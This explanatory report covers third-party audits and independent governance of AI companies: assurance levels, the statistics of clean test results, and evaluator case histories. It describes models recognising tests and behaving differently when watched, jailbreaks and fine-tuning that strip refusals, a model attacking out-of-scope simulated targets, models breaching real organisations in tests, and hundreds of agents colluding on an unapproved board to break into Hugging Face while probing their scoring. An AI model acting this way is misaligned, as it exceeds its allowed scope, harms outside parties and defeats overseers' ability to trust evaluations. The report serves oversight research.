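# Third-party audits and founder-independent governance of AI companies: what they can and cannot guarantee

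## What these checks are and why they are proposed

Third-party audits and founder-independent governance are two kinds of outside check on AI companies. In a third-party audit, an outside organization examines what the company claims, builds and does. Founder-independent governance gives power over the company to a body that its founders do not appoint and cannot dismiss. Most of the debate concerns frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which develop the most capable general-purpose models.

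Both proposals address the same problem. An AI company knows how it trained a model, which tests it ran and what its own staff worry about. Customers, governments and the public mostly see the finished product and whatever the company decides to publish. The company also earns money by releasing the model and falls behind competitors when it waits. So it has both the best information about a danger and a strong reason to judge that danger acceptable, and outsiders have no good way to tell whether its judgment is correct.

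Publishing everything would not solve this. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. A full account of how a model might help someone build a biological weapon would itself be dangerous to publish. The paper proposes that an auditor see the confidential material and publish a conclusion that others can rely on. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) had already proposed giving outside auditors privileged access so that they could check developers' claims about safety, security, privacy and fairness.

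### Who checks, and what kind of check

In a first-party check, a company examines its own products. A second-party check comes from the other party to a contract with the company. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) gives the example of a public agency that buys an AI product and has it assessed for bias. In a third-party audit, an outside body that did not build what it examines checks a company's claims, systems or practices against stated criteria.

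The definition just given counts an audit firm hired by the company as a third party, but definitions differ on this. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls a hired outsider an "external" auditor and reserves "third party" for someone the company did not hire, such as a regulator, a journalist or a nonprofit. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) classes hired auditors as second-party. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses a looser definition, requiring only that the assessor be outside the team that built the system.

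This matters because readers may assume that "third-party" means the company did not pick the assessor. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), safety claims about AI still rest entirely on tests that companies run or on vendors that companies select. "Entirely" seems too strong, since outsiders also test public products without permission, but much of what is now called third-party assessment would not qualify under the strict definition. It is probably clearer to keep the broad definition and judge auditor independence (freedom from financial, personal and contractual ties that could shape the findings) separately in each case.

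Audits also differ from evaluations, though people use the two words interchangeably. An evaluation tests what an AI system can or will do, typically by giving it a set of questions or scenarios and analysing its responses. An audit may use the results as evidence, but it covers more than the system's behaviour. If an evaluation shows that a model refuses nearly all requests for help with hacking, for example, an auditor would want to know whether the company had promised that level of refusal, whether the tested version is the one on sale, and who inside the company approved the release.

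A certification is a formal statement that a product or organisation has met a published standard, often for a limited period. It gives buyers a simple mark but leaves out most of the detail. In a government inspection, a public authority examines a company under legal powers and can usually demand documents or entry without the company's consent. Governments also test AI systems without such powers. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have tested models before release and, as Brundage and colleagues report, found safety problems that the developers then addressed.

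### From criteria to consequence

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) collected more than 1,440 public comments on how to hold AI companies to account. Its *AI Accountability Policy Report* describes accountability as a chain in which information flows to independent evaluators, whose evaluations feed into consequences such as liability and regulation. For an audit, it helps to divide this chain into smaller steps: criteria, access, testing, finding, report and consequence.

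An auditor first needs criteria to audit against. These can come from a law, common industry practice or the company's own safety framework, which sets out publicly which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Brundage and colleagues observe that if a company claims only that it "thought about safety", people learn little from having that claim confirmed.

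Access is what the company allows the auditor to see and use. Commenters quoted in NTIA's *Requisites for AI Accountability* named lack of access as one of the main barriers to accountability. At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators of frontier models could do little more than send inputs to the models and read the outputs.

Evaluators need time as well as access. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, five business days to examine the Astra model before its public release. SecureBio got four and narrowed its assessment. According to a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

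A finding is a judgement about what the evidence means, and making that judgement may be a different job from testing. In *notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, Buck separates "fact generation" (running the test) from "evidence analysis" (working out what all the facts mean together). He finds it odd that papers such as *Frontier AI Auditing* combine the two, because they require different skills and most of the relevant facts will probably come from the company anyway. If he is right, an excellent testing organisation could still be the wrong one to judge whether a company is managing its risks.

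The report determines who learns of the finding. An auditor can state the facts, or can say only that things look acceptable based on facts kept private. The second kind of report protects secrets, but readers must trust the auditor's judgement as well as their honesty.

NTIA's *Earned Trust through AI System Assurance* (2024) states, "Disclosure alone does not make an AI actor accountable." Customers, courts, regulators or directors also have to act on what they learn.

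If any one of these links fails, the whole chain fails. A rigorous test against an empty criterion shows nothing useful, and a damning report may change nothing if no one has to act on it. The one partial exception is when a company hears of a fault in private and repairs it, which removes the fault but gives outsiders no evidence about the company. Even small weaknesses in each link add up. If, for illustration, each of the six links had a 90% chance of holding, independently of the others, the full chain would hold with probability 0.9⁶, or about 53%. Real failures are unlikely to be independent, since a company that restricts access may well also resist publication.

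### The case for looking from outside

The most common argument for these checks is that companies should not assess their own systems. Brundage and colleagues find two faults in self-assessment. A company's own testers may miss a risk because they share their colleagues' assumptions or lack some specialist knowledge, or they may see it but come under pressure to approve the system in time for a launch. Outsiders help with both problems only if they know enough to notice what insiders missed and have different incentives, and neither is guaranteed. Apollo Research, which itself audits AI systems, warns in *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* that auditors who depend on a few large customers have a clear incentive to please them. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have encountered the people they assess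 before.

Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI in October 2024 after seven years, co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a US nonprofit launched in January 2026 on the argument that AI companies should not be left to check their own work. Speaking of his time at OpenAI, he told Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, that no one forces AI companies to work with outside experts: "They kind of write their own rules." In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage writes that the institute wants to make auditing of frontier AI "effective and universal". It plans to draft standards, build tools, run pilot audits with companies and press for policies that reward auditing, such as insurance prices that take audits into account. It does not intend to become a large audit firm. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published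 with the launch, sets out the programme, including the AI Assurance Levels, a four-step scale of how much confidence an audit supports.

At its launch, AVERI had raised $7.5 million of a planned $13 million, which would pay for 14 staff over two years. Brundage says no donor provides a majority of its money, but one backer, the AI Underwriting Company, is a specialist insurer that writes standards for AI and would benefit from auditors who check compliance with them. Five AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have offered AVERI free use of their models.

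A separate argument for ongoing audits is that AI systems change after they are tested. Companies adjust the model and the software around it, and users find new uses for it. Brundage and colleagues say an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, so they want audit findings to lapse automatically when their assumptions stop holding. They also want auditors to examine models that a company uses only internally, since a model can do harm before it is released to customers. These proposals require auditors to have continuing access and to hear about changes as they happen. When Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field in December 2025, they found one-off assessments instead.

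These checks are also meant to help people who have to make decisions about AI without being experts in it. A hospital choosing a model cannot investigate every developer. Insurers struggle to price AI risks, and some exclude them; early cyber insurers had similar trouble until standard security assessments supplied usable data. Regulators and courts need some record of whether a company took reasonable care. Without comparable evidence, a careless developer can make the same claims as a careful one while spending less on precautions. Comparability requires common criteria and wide participation, but Buck notes that assessments that rank companies give them more reason to withhold information. It also requires test results to carry over to ordinary use, which is probably the weakest assumption. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI systems,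 told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure results are informative much beyond the test settings.

These arguments leave open whether the outsider should be private or public. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors under public supervision. They argue that governments struggle to hire and keep experts, and that a mainly private system avoids putting all oversight in one institution's hands. New York State's research centre, by contrast, will test AI models itself, according to *New York will independently test AI models* (Shanklin, 2026).

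The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large technology companies, argues that audits should not be the main policy response to harmful AI because they leave the imbalance of power between those companies and the public untouched (cited in Center for American Progress, 2023). Apollo Research concedes a related danger, that companies could use audits as fig leaves. The objection about power does not show that audits are useless, but it does identify a limit on them, since an auditor can tell a company to stop but whoever controls the company decides whether it does.

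### Shares, boards and founders

An ordinary share gives its holder a vote and a claim on the company's profits. Shareholders elect the board of directors, which appoints and can dismiss the chief executive. The board also has the last word on major decisions, which can include whether to release a model. In US law, directors owe the company a duty of care (to inform themselves and act diligently) and a duty of loyalty (to put the company's interests before their own). In a conventional company, these duties serve the shareholders' interests. Courts give directors considerable discretion in judging those interests, so a board can usually defend delaying a risky product as good for the business in the long run.

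Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. This lets them give safety more weight, but whoever holds the voting shares still elects them.

A company can separate votes from ownership by issuing dual-class shares, in which one class carries more votes than another. Companies typically do this so that founders can sell most of the company and keep control of it. If a founder owns 10% of the shares, with ten votes each, and investors own the other 90%, with one vote each, the founder casts 100 of every 190 votes, or about 53%. If that company lists on a US stock exchange, it counts as a controlled company, meaning that one holder or group elects most of the directors. The exchanges exempt controlled companies from some governance rules, including the rule that most directors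 be independent.

Suppose an auditor reports that a new model could help an amateur carry out a serious cyberattack, and recommends holding it back. The founder, who is also chief executive, disagrees. The board can formally overrule a chief executive, but a founder with most of the shareholder votes can usually replace the directors who did so, and the directors know this when they vote. Even if the audit was done perfectly, someone the founder cannot remove must have the power to enforce its recommendation against the founder's wishes, such as a regulator or a trust or nonprofit with the right to choose directors.

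Founder-independent governance helps with safety only if the body that holds the power has a reason to use it and learns of audit findings in time to act. Taking power away from founders does not guarantee that cautious people will hold it, because outside investors may want to release a model more than the founder does.

### Four possible guarantees

Financial auditors do not promise that a clean audit rules out fraud, but the public believes it does. Auditors call this difference the "expectations gap." AI audits can easily cause the same confusion, because people who hear that a company has been audited might expect that a problem will be found, that it will be disclosed, that it will be fixed, or that harm will be prevented.

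Auditors are responsible for finding problems, but even here they can guarantee only a limited amount. Apollo Research says current methods can at best prove that a dangerous capability is present, not that it is absent. Evidence can still be useful without being proof. For example, Mallen told NPR there is now fairly strong evidence that current AI systems that cheat on their tasks are not doing so in pursuit of some very long-term goal.

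Disclosure depends on the contract or the law, and a problem can be disclosed without customers hearing of it if only some recipients get the full report. Brundage and colleagues would give the full version to the board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while the public would get a summary or a redacted text.

Fixing the problem requires both someone with authority over the company and a known remedy. Apollo Research admits that an auditor may be able to say that a system is unsafe to deploy but not how to make it safe. In that case, the only effective response is to withhold the system or restrict its use, which costs the company the most.

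Preventing harm requires still more. The decision has to come before the damage, the fix has to work outside the laboratory, and the same harm must not come about in another way, such as through theft of the model or a competitor's release of an equally capable one. A company's auditor and board can do something about theft, but they have no power over a competitor.

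## What outside testing can and cannot establish about an AI system

What an auditor can find depends first on the access the company grants. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) applies a distinction from software testing to AI. With black-box access, the auditor sends inputs to the system and reads the outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor inspect the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) and activations (the values it computes while processing an input), and fine-tune the model (train it further). Grey-box access is anything in between, such as seeing the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word. The paper also introduces "outside-the-box" access, which covers code, documentation, training data and the results of the company's own tests.

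### Queries only

An auditor can show that a failure exists by querying the model. If the model gives working instructions for making a nerve agent, the auditor doesn't need to see the weights to know that it can produce them. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because the auditor observes the system itself instead of relying on a description of it. Black-box testing also works on models of any design and exposes few of the company's secrets.

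An auditor who finds no faults in a language model cannot conclude that it has none, because the model accepts a practically unlimited range of inputs and the auditor has to guess which ones matter. Casper and colleagues point out that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. A company that knows the test questions can also train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying fault.

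Queries alone often cannot show why a system behaved well. A refusal may come from the model or from a separate filter that blocks certain requests. This matters if someone steals the weights, because the thief gets the model without the filter. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't help much, since Casper and colleagues report that such explanations tend not to match the model's actual reasoning.

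### Internals and fine-tuning

An auditor with white-box access can search for failures more efficiently by calculating how small changes to an input would affect the output, then following the changes that lead towards a failure. For language models, this often produces strings of gibberish that a human tester would be unlikely to try. Casper and colleagues report that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 began this way. Researchers developed them on an open model, whose internals they could see, and then found that they also worked on the closed ones. An auditor limited to queries can therefore get some of the benefit of white-box access by developing attacks on an open model, but cannot count on them working on the closed one.

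Fine-tuning lets an auditor test what a model is capable of, beyond how the finished product behaves. Companies train models to refuse dangerous requests, but the dangerous knowledge may remain in the model, and further training on a small number of harmful examples can remove the refusals almost entirely. An auditor who does this learns what the model could do for someone who stole it or found a way around its safeguards.

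Access to a model's internals can also provide some evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An auditor who is worried that a model will answer conservatives and liberals differently can use queries only to collect conversations in which this doesn't seem to happen. With access to the activations, the auditor can train a classifier to detect whether the user has revealed their politics. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't representing that information and so can't adapt its answers to it. This isn't proof, because the classifier may have been too weak to find the information. Casper and colleagues describe such methods as imperfect, and fully understanding how a large model computes its answers was still an open problem when they wrote.

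### Documents, logs and staff

Documents, logs and interviews let an auditor check claims about the company, such as whether it ran the tests it describes, whether it reported all of them, and who approved a release. They also help the auditor decide what to test. For example, if the people who rated a model's answers in training came from a narrow group, the auditor knows to look for that group's biases. The training data itself can also be worth examining, because researchers have found child sexual abuse material in widely used datasets, where earlier users had overlooked it.

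A company writes its own documents, which may describe procedures that staff do not follow. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to compare release checklists and decision records with what staff in different departments say happened. But an auditor cannot learn from even a complete set of records how a model will respond to an input that nobody has tried. An auditor needs both documents and tests to conclude that the company kept its promises and that the model is safe.

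### The AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which combine an audit's access, duration and methods. A higher level means that the audit's conclusion deserves more confidence, not that the company is safer. Auditors working at the highest level could conclude with great confidence that a company's safeguards are poor.

| Level | Duration | Main evidence | What it can detect | What it can miss |
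|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks | Queries to several versions of one system, with safety filters on and off; company statements and some interviews | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Capabilities that take skill to bring out; practice that departs from the documents; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access; internal documents, samples of logs, interviews across departments | Carelessness; selective reporting of good results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in areas outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
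| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; authority to examine anything; continuous monitoring | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Tampering with the monitoring; collusion between several parties; compromised hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several separate audit teams, unannounced inspections, tamper-evident records, hardware checks | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of evading checks; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

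The biggest difference between the levels is how far the auditor has to trust the company. At AAL-1, the auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, repeats a sample of the company's tests and checks that the tested model is the one in use, but still assumes that the company isn't actively lying. At AAL-3, the auditor mostly drops that assumption. AAL-4 is meant to work even if the company has the money and motive to cheat. Brundage and colleagues borrowed the idea from arms control and think it might eventually be used to verify a safety agreement between the United States and China.

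In January 2026, the paper placed the best existing assessments at AAL-1. Its few examples include a review by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk. The paper recommended AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, and it projected that AAL-2 would become achievable by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in it. AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible. The paper's dates for them were "possibly" early 2027 and late 2027, which looks optimistic because much of the monitoring technology is still at the research stage. Its rough cost estimates were $300,000–$600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, about $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for AAL-3 and AAL-4.

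The higher assurance levels remove more doubt about the company than about the model. Brundage and colleagues note that even at AAL-3, the remaining uncertainties include unknown weaknesses in the methods for training models to behave well. An honest company with perfect records would still have to infer a model's future behaviour from a limited number of tests.

### What a clean set of tests proves

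Suppose an auditor runs *n* independent tests and sees no failures. If the system fails each test with probability *p*, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance is 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* for large *n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

A thousand clean tests are consistent with a failure rate of 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. The true rate could be far lower, or zero, but the tests can't show that. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 runs has about a 10% chance (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) of appearing in 1,000 tests. An auditor who wants a 95% chance of seeing it needs to run about 30,000 tests.

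A clean result on a small test set gives good evidence about common failures but almost none about rare ones, which include many of the catastrophic failures that people most want to rule out. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much such a result should change someone's mind. AdvBench, a popular set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If someone thinks a model is equally likely to give harmful answers to 1% or 0.5% of such prompts, 520 clean answers should lower the probability they give to the higher rate from 50% to about 7%. If the two rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, that probability should fall only to about 43%.

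These calculations assume that the tests are independent, but tests usually aren't. Test writers often produce many prompts by rewording a few templates, and a model that handles one version tends to handle the others. If 1,000 prompts come in families of 25, with a modest correlation of 0.1 between results in the same family, the standard correction that Kaur uses shows that they carry about as much information as 294 independent prompts. As a rough approximation, that raises the upper bound from 0.3% to 1%.

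A reported failure rate also depends on what counts as one test. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that four of 328 prompts led to a response worse than a standard refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses, so readers can't calculate how often a user would get one.

The scoring can also go wrong. *ASSERT* (2026), which describes a system for auditing generative AI, notes that errors add up when a grader checks each conversation against several criteria. If there are ten criteria, each with an independent 1% false alarm rate, about 10% of harmless conversations would count as failures. Graders can also miss real failures, so a clean result may partly reflect the grader's mistakes.

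### Why real use is harder

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) compares the hundreds or thousands of queries in a test set with the billions that models answer each day. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 queries would probably not appear in 1,000 tests, but at a billion queries a day it would occur about 100,000 times daily.

Testing the right kinds of case is harder than running enough tests, which at least has a known formula. The 3/*n* bound applies only if people use the system in the way the auditor tested it. If a model fails on most requests in Welsh and the auditor tested it only in English, a million more tests in English would make the estimate for English very precise but would not reveal the failures in Welsh. *ASSERT* makes the general point that additional tests narrow the uncertainty about the kinds of case the audit covers, but the kinds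 it leaves out can't affect the result.

Kaur measured how similar two standard test sets of harmful prompts are to about 9,000 real user queries. The prompts within the test sets resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. But those queries came mostly from ordinary users, and a test set of attacks should probably look different from ordinary use. Comparing the test sets with real attacks is harder, because Kaur knows of no large public collection of such attacks.

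Attackers also adapt when a system refuses a request. They can rephrase it, try another language or ask again. If a prompt works 1% of the time, an attacker who sends it 300 times has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Attackers who find a more reliable prompt can share it, so a failure that was rare in testing may become common in use.

Jones and colleagues offer a partial solution to the problem of scale. They measure the probability that each query will produce a harmful answer, rather than recording only whether it did. Most queries have a tiny probability, and much of the risk comes from the few with the highest. They found that these highest probabilities grow predictably as the number of queries rises, so testers can extend the trend beyond the test set. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten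 of the true figure.

A factor of ten is a wide margin, but it is a lot better than knowing only that 900 queries produced no failure. The method needs either many repeated samples for each query or access to the model's output probabilities. It also assumes that later queries come from the same distribution as the tests and that attackers don't adapt, so it doesn't solve the two harder problems.

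### Showing that a capability is absent

Testers can show that a model has a capability with one reproducible success, but if they fail a hundred times, the model may lack the capability or they may not know how to bring it out. Apollo Research's warning that current methods can at best prove that a capability is present still seems right, though some failures are much stronger evidence than others that the model lacks it.

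Kaur measures this by asking how often a test would succeed on a dangerous model and how often on an acceptably safe one. Suppose a skilled red-teaming campaign, in which experts deliberately try to make a system misbehave and adjust their approach as they go, would succeed 90% of the time on a dangerous model and 10% of the time on a safe one. If one such campaign fails to make the model misbehave, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. If the question were whether a model misbehaves once in 1,000 prompts or once in 2,000, it would take about 4,400 fixed prompts with no misbehavior to provide the same strength of evidence. A campaign that succeeds equally often on both kinds of model provides no evidence about which kind is being tested, however high its success rate.

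Testers have to try the campaign on a dangerous model to know that it would succeed 90% of the time on such a model. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build models with a known dangerous capability for comparison but almost never publish how often their tests detect it. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell whether a failed attempt reflects a safe model or a weak test. Testers may also be tempted to overcount their trials. An expert who sends 100 prompts, each a response to the last answer, has run one trial, and has to start from scratch to run a second.

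### Models that recognise a test

Outside testing relies on a model behaving in a test as it would in use. A model that can tell the two apart, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, might behave well only because it is being tested, or deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous capabilities. A test can also make a model look worse than it would be in use, if the model misbehaves because it has worked out that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

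*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a study with co-authors from the UK AI Security Institute, measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. The researchers collected 746 transcripts, some of each kind, and asked each model which was which. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model scored highest.

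Comparisons between companies are less reliable. Every model tended to judge conversations written by Claude as more realistic than others, and the choice of transcripts could change the ranking. Li and colleagues corrected for some of this. More importantly, they measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, which doesn't show that models consider the question unprompted or act on the answer.

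Evidence is mixed on whether a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises two experiments that edited models' written reasoning. In the first, reported by Apollo Research and OpenAI in September 2025, adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often the models took covert actions. In the second, by Knecht and colleagues in 2026, similar edits had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. These results may not conflict, since the effect could easily depend on the model and the task, but they make it hard to predict how far evaluation awareness distorts any particular audit.

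Auditors cannot reliably measure how often a model recognises a test by counting how often it mentions being tested. Li and colleagues report that Anthropic found such remarks rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites a rate of roughly 9% for Claude Opus 4.7 in one alignment evaluation. The evaluations may differ, and a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that the newer model recognises fewer tests.

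If a model adopts a single strategy whenever it recognises a test, a thousand results may reflect that strategy and contain little more information than a few. Access to the model's internals is more promising than further testing. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its activations so that during tests it behaved as it did with real users. It is unclear how well this works on models that developed such behaviour without being deliberately trained to. Sometimes the auditor's best option is to draw no conclusion. The same paper, citing an Anthropic document, reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

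### Changes after the audit and systems that auditors never see

A system's behaviour depends on much more than its weights. The company can change the model's standing instructions, the filters on inputs and outputs, the tools the model can use, or the rules that decide which of several models answers a request. Brundage and colleagues use the term configuration drift for the resulting problem, in which an audit accurately describes one configuration while customers use another. For instance, a refusal rate measured before the company gave a chatbot access to email is weak evidence of what the chatbot will do with someone's inbox.

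One proposal is to match how often auditors check something to how quickly it changes. An auditor might examine a company's governance and safety culture once or twice a year, review training runs and releases as they happen, and use automated monitoring for day-to-day changes in behaviour. There is no agreed standard for how large a change should trigger a new audit. Too low a threshold would fill auditors' time with trivial updates, while too high a threshold could let a company make a series of small changes that together amount to a different system without triggering an audit.

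Systems used only inside the company are harder to test because an auditor may not know they exist. Alongside its public products, a company typically has research models, unfinished versions and internal tools, some with wider permissions and weaker safeguards. An accurate audit of the public product can therefore miss the company's most dangerous system.

Auditors at AAL-1 and AAL-2 depend on the company to disclose such systems. At AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors use compute accounting, which tracks what the company's computing power was used for. If a large amount of computing is unaccounted for, the company may have trained or run a model that it didn't disclose. They admit that this is technically difficult. It would probably work better for detecting large training runs than for detecting a small team that removes an existing model's safeguards.

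### Trade secrets and security

The most obvious objection to deeper access is that it creates new ways for secrets to leak. Competitors or criminals could use a stolen model and run it without the company's safeguards. An auditor who works for several rivals might also carry ideas between them. Brundage and colleagues say that at least two frontier AI companies have already had research-related intellectual property stolen.

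Casper and colleagues reply that auditors don't need a copy of the model. A company can keep the weights on its own servers and let auditors fine-tune the model or run interpretability tools remotely. Auditors could also develop their tests on a mock version and submit them to run on the real one. For more sensitive work, they could visit a secure facility, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear sites. Contracts and professional penalties would discourage auditors from disclosing what they learned.

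These measures reduce the risk without removing it. Some combinations of internal data would let an auditor reconstruct the weights, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that making remote access both flexible and secure is an unsolved problem. Their best argument is that the company's own employees already see these secrets, and competitors regularly try to hire them, so a well-supervised auditor may add little to the existing risk. That argument is weaker for a large audit team, or for one whose own computers are poorly protected.

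Auditors also need to keep their test questions private, because a company that sees them can train its next model on them, and the test then loses its value. Brundage and colleagues want companies to commit not to view, keep or train on these materials without permission. They also suggest putting distinctive text in the tests so that auditors can later check whether a model has learned it.

Some requests for access will be unreasonable, and a company needs a way to contest them. But companies can also use secrecy as an excuse to avoid scrutiny. Brundage and colleagues propose quick, independent mediation of disputes and would let auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company withholds evidence without adequate justification. At the least, an audit report should list what the auditor asked for and didn't get.

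### False assurance

Another objection is that a passed audit may do more harm than no audit. A customer who hears that a model "passed" may stop asking questions, even if the auditor spent three weeks on one version of one product. A company might prefer a shallow audit for this reason, and the risk is greater if it chooses and pays the auditor.

The usual recommendation is that an audit report should state exactly what the auditor did. Casper and colleagues say that interpreting an audit properly requires knowing the auditor's access and methods. *The Evaluation Differential* proposes a procedure that turns test results into a deliberately narrow claim instead of a general score. Kaur would require companies to publish the number of independent tests, the number of failures and the upper bound on the failure rate. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from AI developers and found only one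 harm-rate result that gave the exact numbers of both failures and tests.

Stating the scope helps an insurer or a regulator who reads the whole report. It helps less with people who see only a headline, and financial auditors have never closed their own expectations gap. An expiry date may work better for these readers, because an expired certificate is easy to understand. For findings to lapse automatically, as Brundage and colleagues want, each certificate would also have to list the conditions it rests on, such as the model version, its safety settings and how the company offers it to users.

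Repeat testing makes it more likely that someone will notice when a system changes. It is most useful when the auditor uses new tests, since repeating the same tests mainly shows that the system still passes them.

These remedies don't help when the tests could never have supported the claim. Kaur calculates that finding no failures in 100,000 independent prompts can't even halve the odds that a system has an unacceptable failure rate if that rate is below about one in 70,000 and the acceptable rate is half that. For harms that may be this rare, Kaur recommends that companies say that clean tests cannot certify safety and name the other evidence they are relying on.

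## How outside evaluators have worked with AI companies

Outside evaluators work with AI companies in four main ways. Government institutes test models, contractors run tests for developers, independent researchers investigate incidents, and embedded evaluators work inside a company with much of the access its own staff have. All four depend on the company's consent, but they differ in who picks the question, how much the evaluator sees, and who decides what the public can read.

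### Government testing

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) can run the same tests on unreleased models from rival companies, which the companies cannot do. But neither institute can require a company to provide a model, so each has to stay on good enough terms with the companies to keep getting access.

In 2026, AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It tested Astra before release, with OpenAI's filters against cyberattack requests switched off. The Next Web reports, in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), that in 29.2% of runs Astra attacked simulated targets outside its assigned task without being asked to. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, was 6.3%.

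AISI measured the 29.2% rate with the filters off, so it describes the model rather than the product on sale. If Astra recognised the simulation, the rate may also overstate what it would do to real targets. If AISI tested both models in the same way, the gap between their rates is probably more informative than either rate alone.

AISI reported the results on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI began rolling out Astra. OpenAI may well have known the results sooner, but customers who wanted to use them to decide whether to adopt the model had to wait.

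### Testing by contractors

AI companies also bring in specialists, such as the security company Irregular, for particular tests. The developer usually decides what the contractor will test and supplies the model, and the contractor contributes expertise the developer may lack.

A developer can keep control over what outside evaluators publish. According to *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report published by CNA, evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three access tiers conduct narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, the biosecurity nonprofit that had four days to test Astra, is in this tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, on model evaluations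 and adversarial testing.

A narrow assignment can still be useful, because a specialist may be better than a general auditor at testing whether a model can help with a particular kind of attack. But readers who see only the published results cannot tell whether the company commissioned other tests and kept them private.

Tests of this kind have also caused harm. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the earliest tests took place in April, at least three months before the disclosure. Code from one model, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems.

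To find out whether a model can carry out an attack, testers have to let it try, and the test is safe only if the model cannot reach real systems. When one organisation builds the test environment and another supplies the model, each may assume the other has checked that the model cannot reach them. An audit of a company's testing should therefore cover its contractors' test environments as well as their results.

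These accidents are also better evidence of the models' capabilities than of what the models would do if they knew the targets were real. The breaches show what the models can do against real systems, but a model that believes it is taking part in an exercise may attack a real company without recognising it as one.

### Investigating an incident

From 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report, and METR and Redwood Research published reports of their own.

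METR lists this investigation as a partnership project in its *Featured Research* and calls it "brief" in the report's title. At most 37 days passed between OpenAI's discovery and publication. METR studied the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not approved. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation scored them, rather than to steal the answers.

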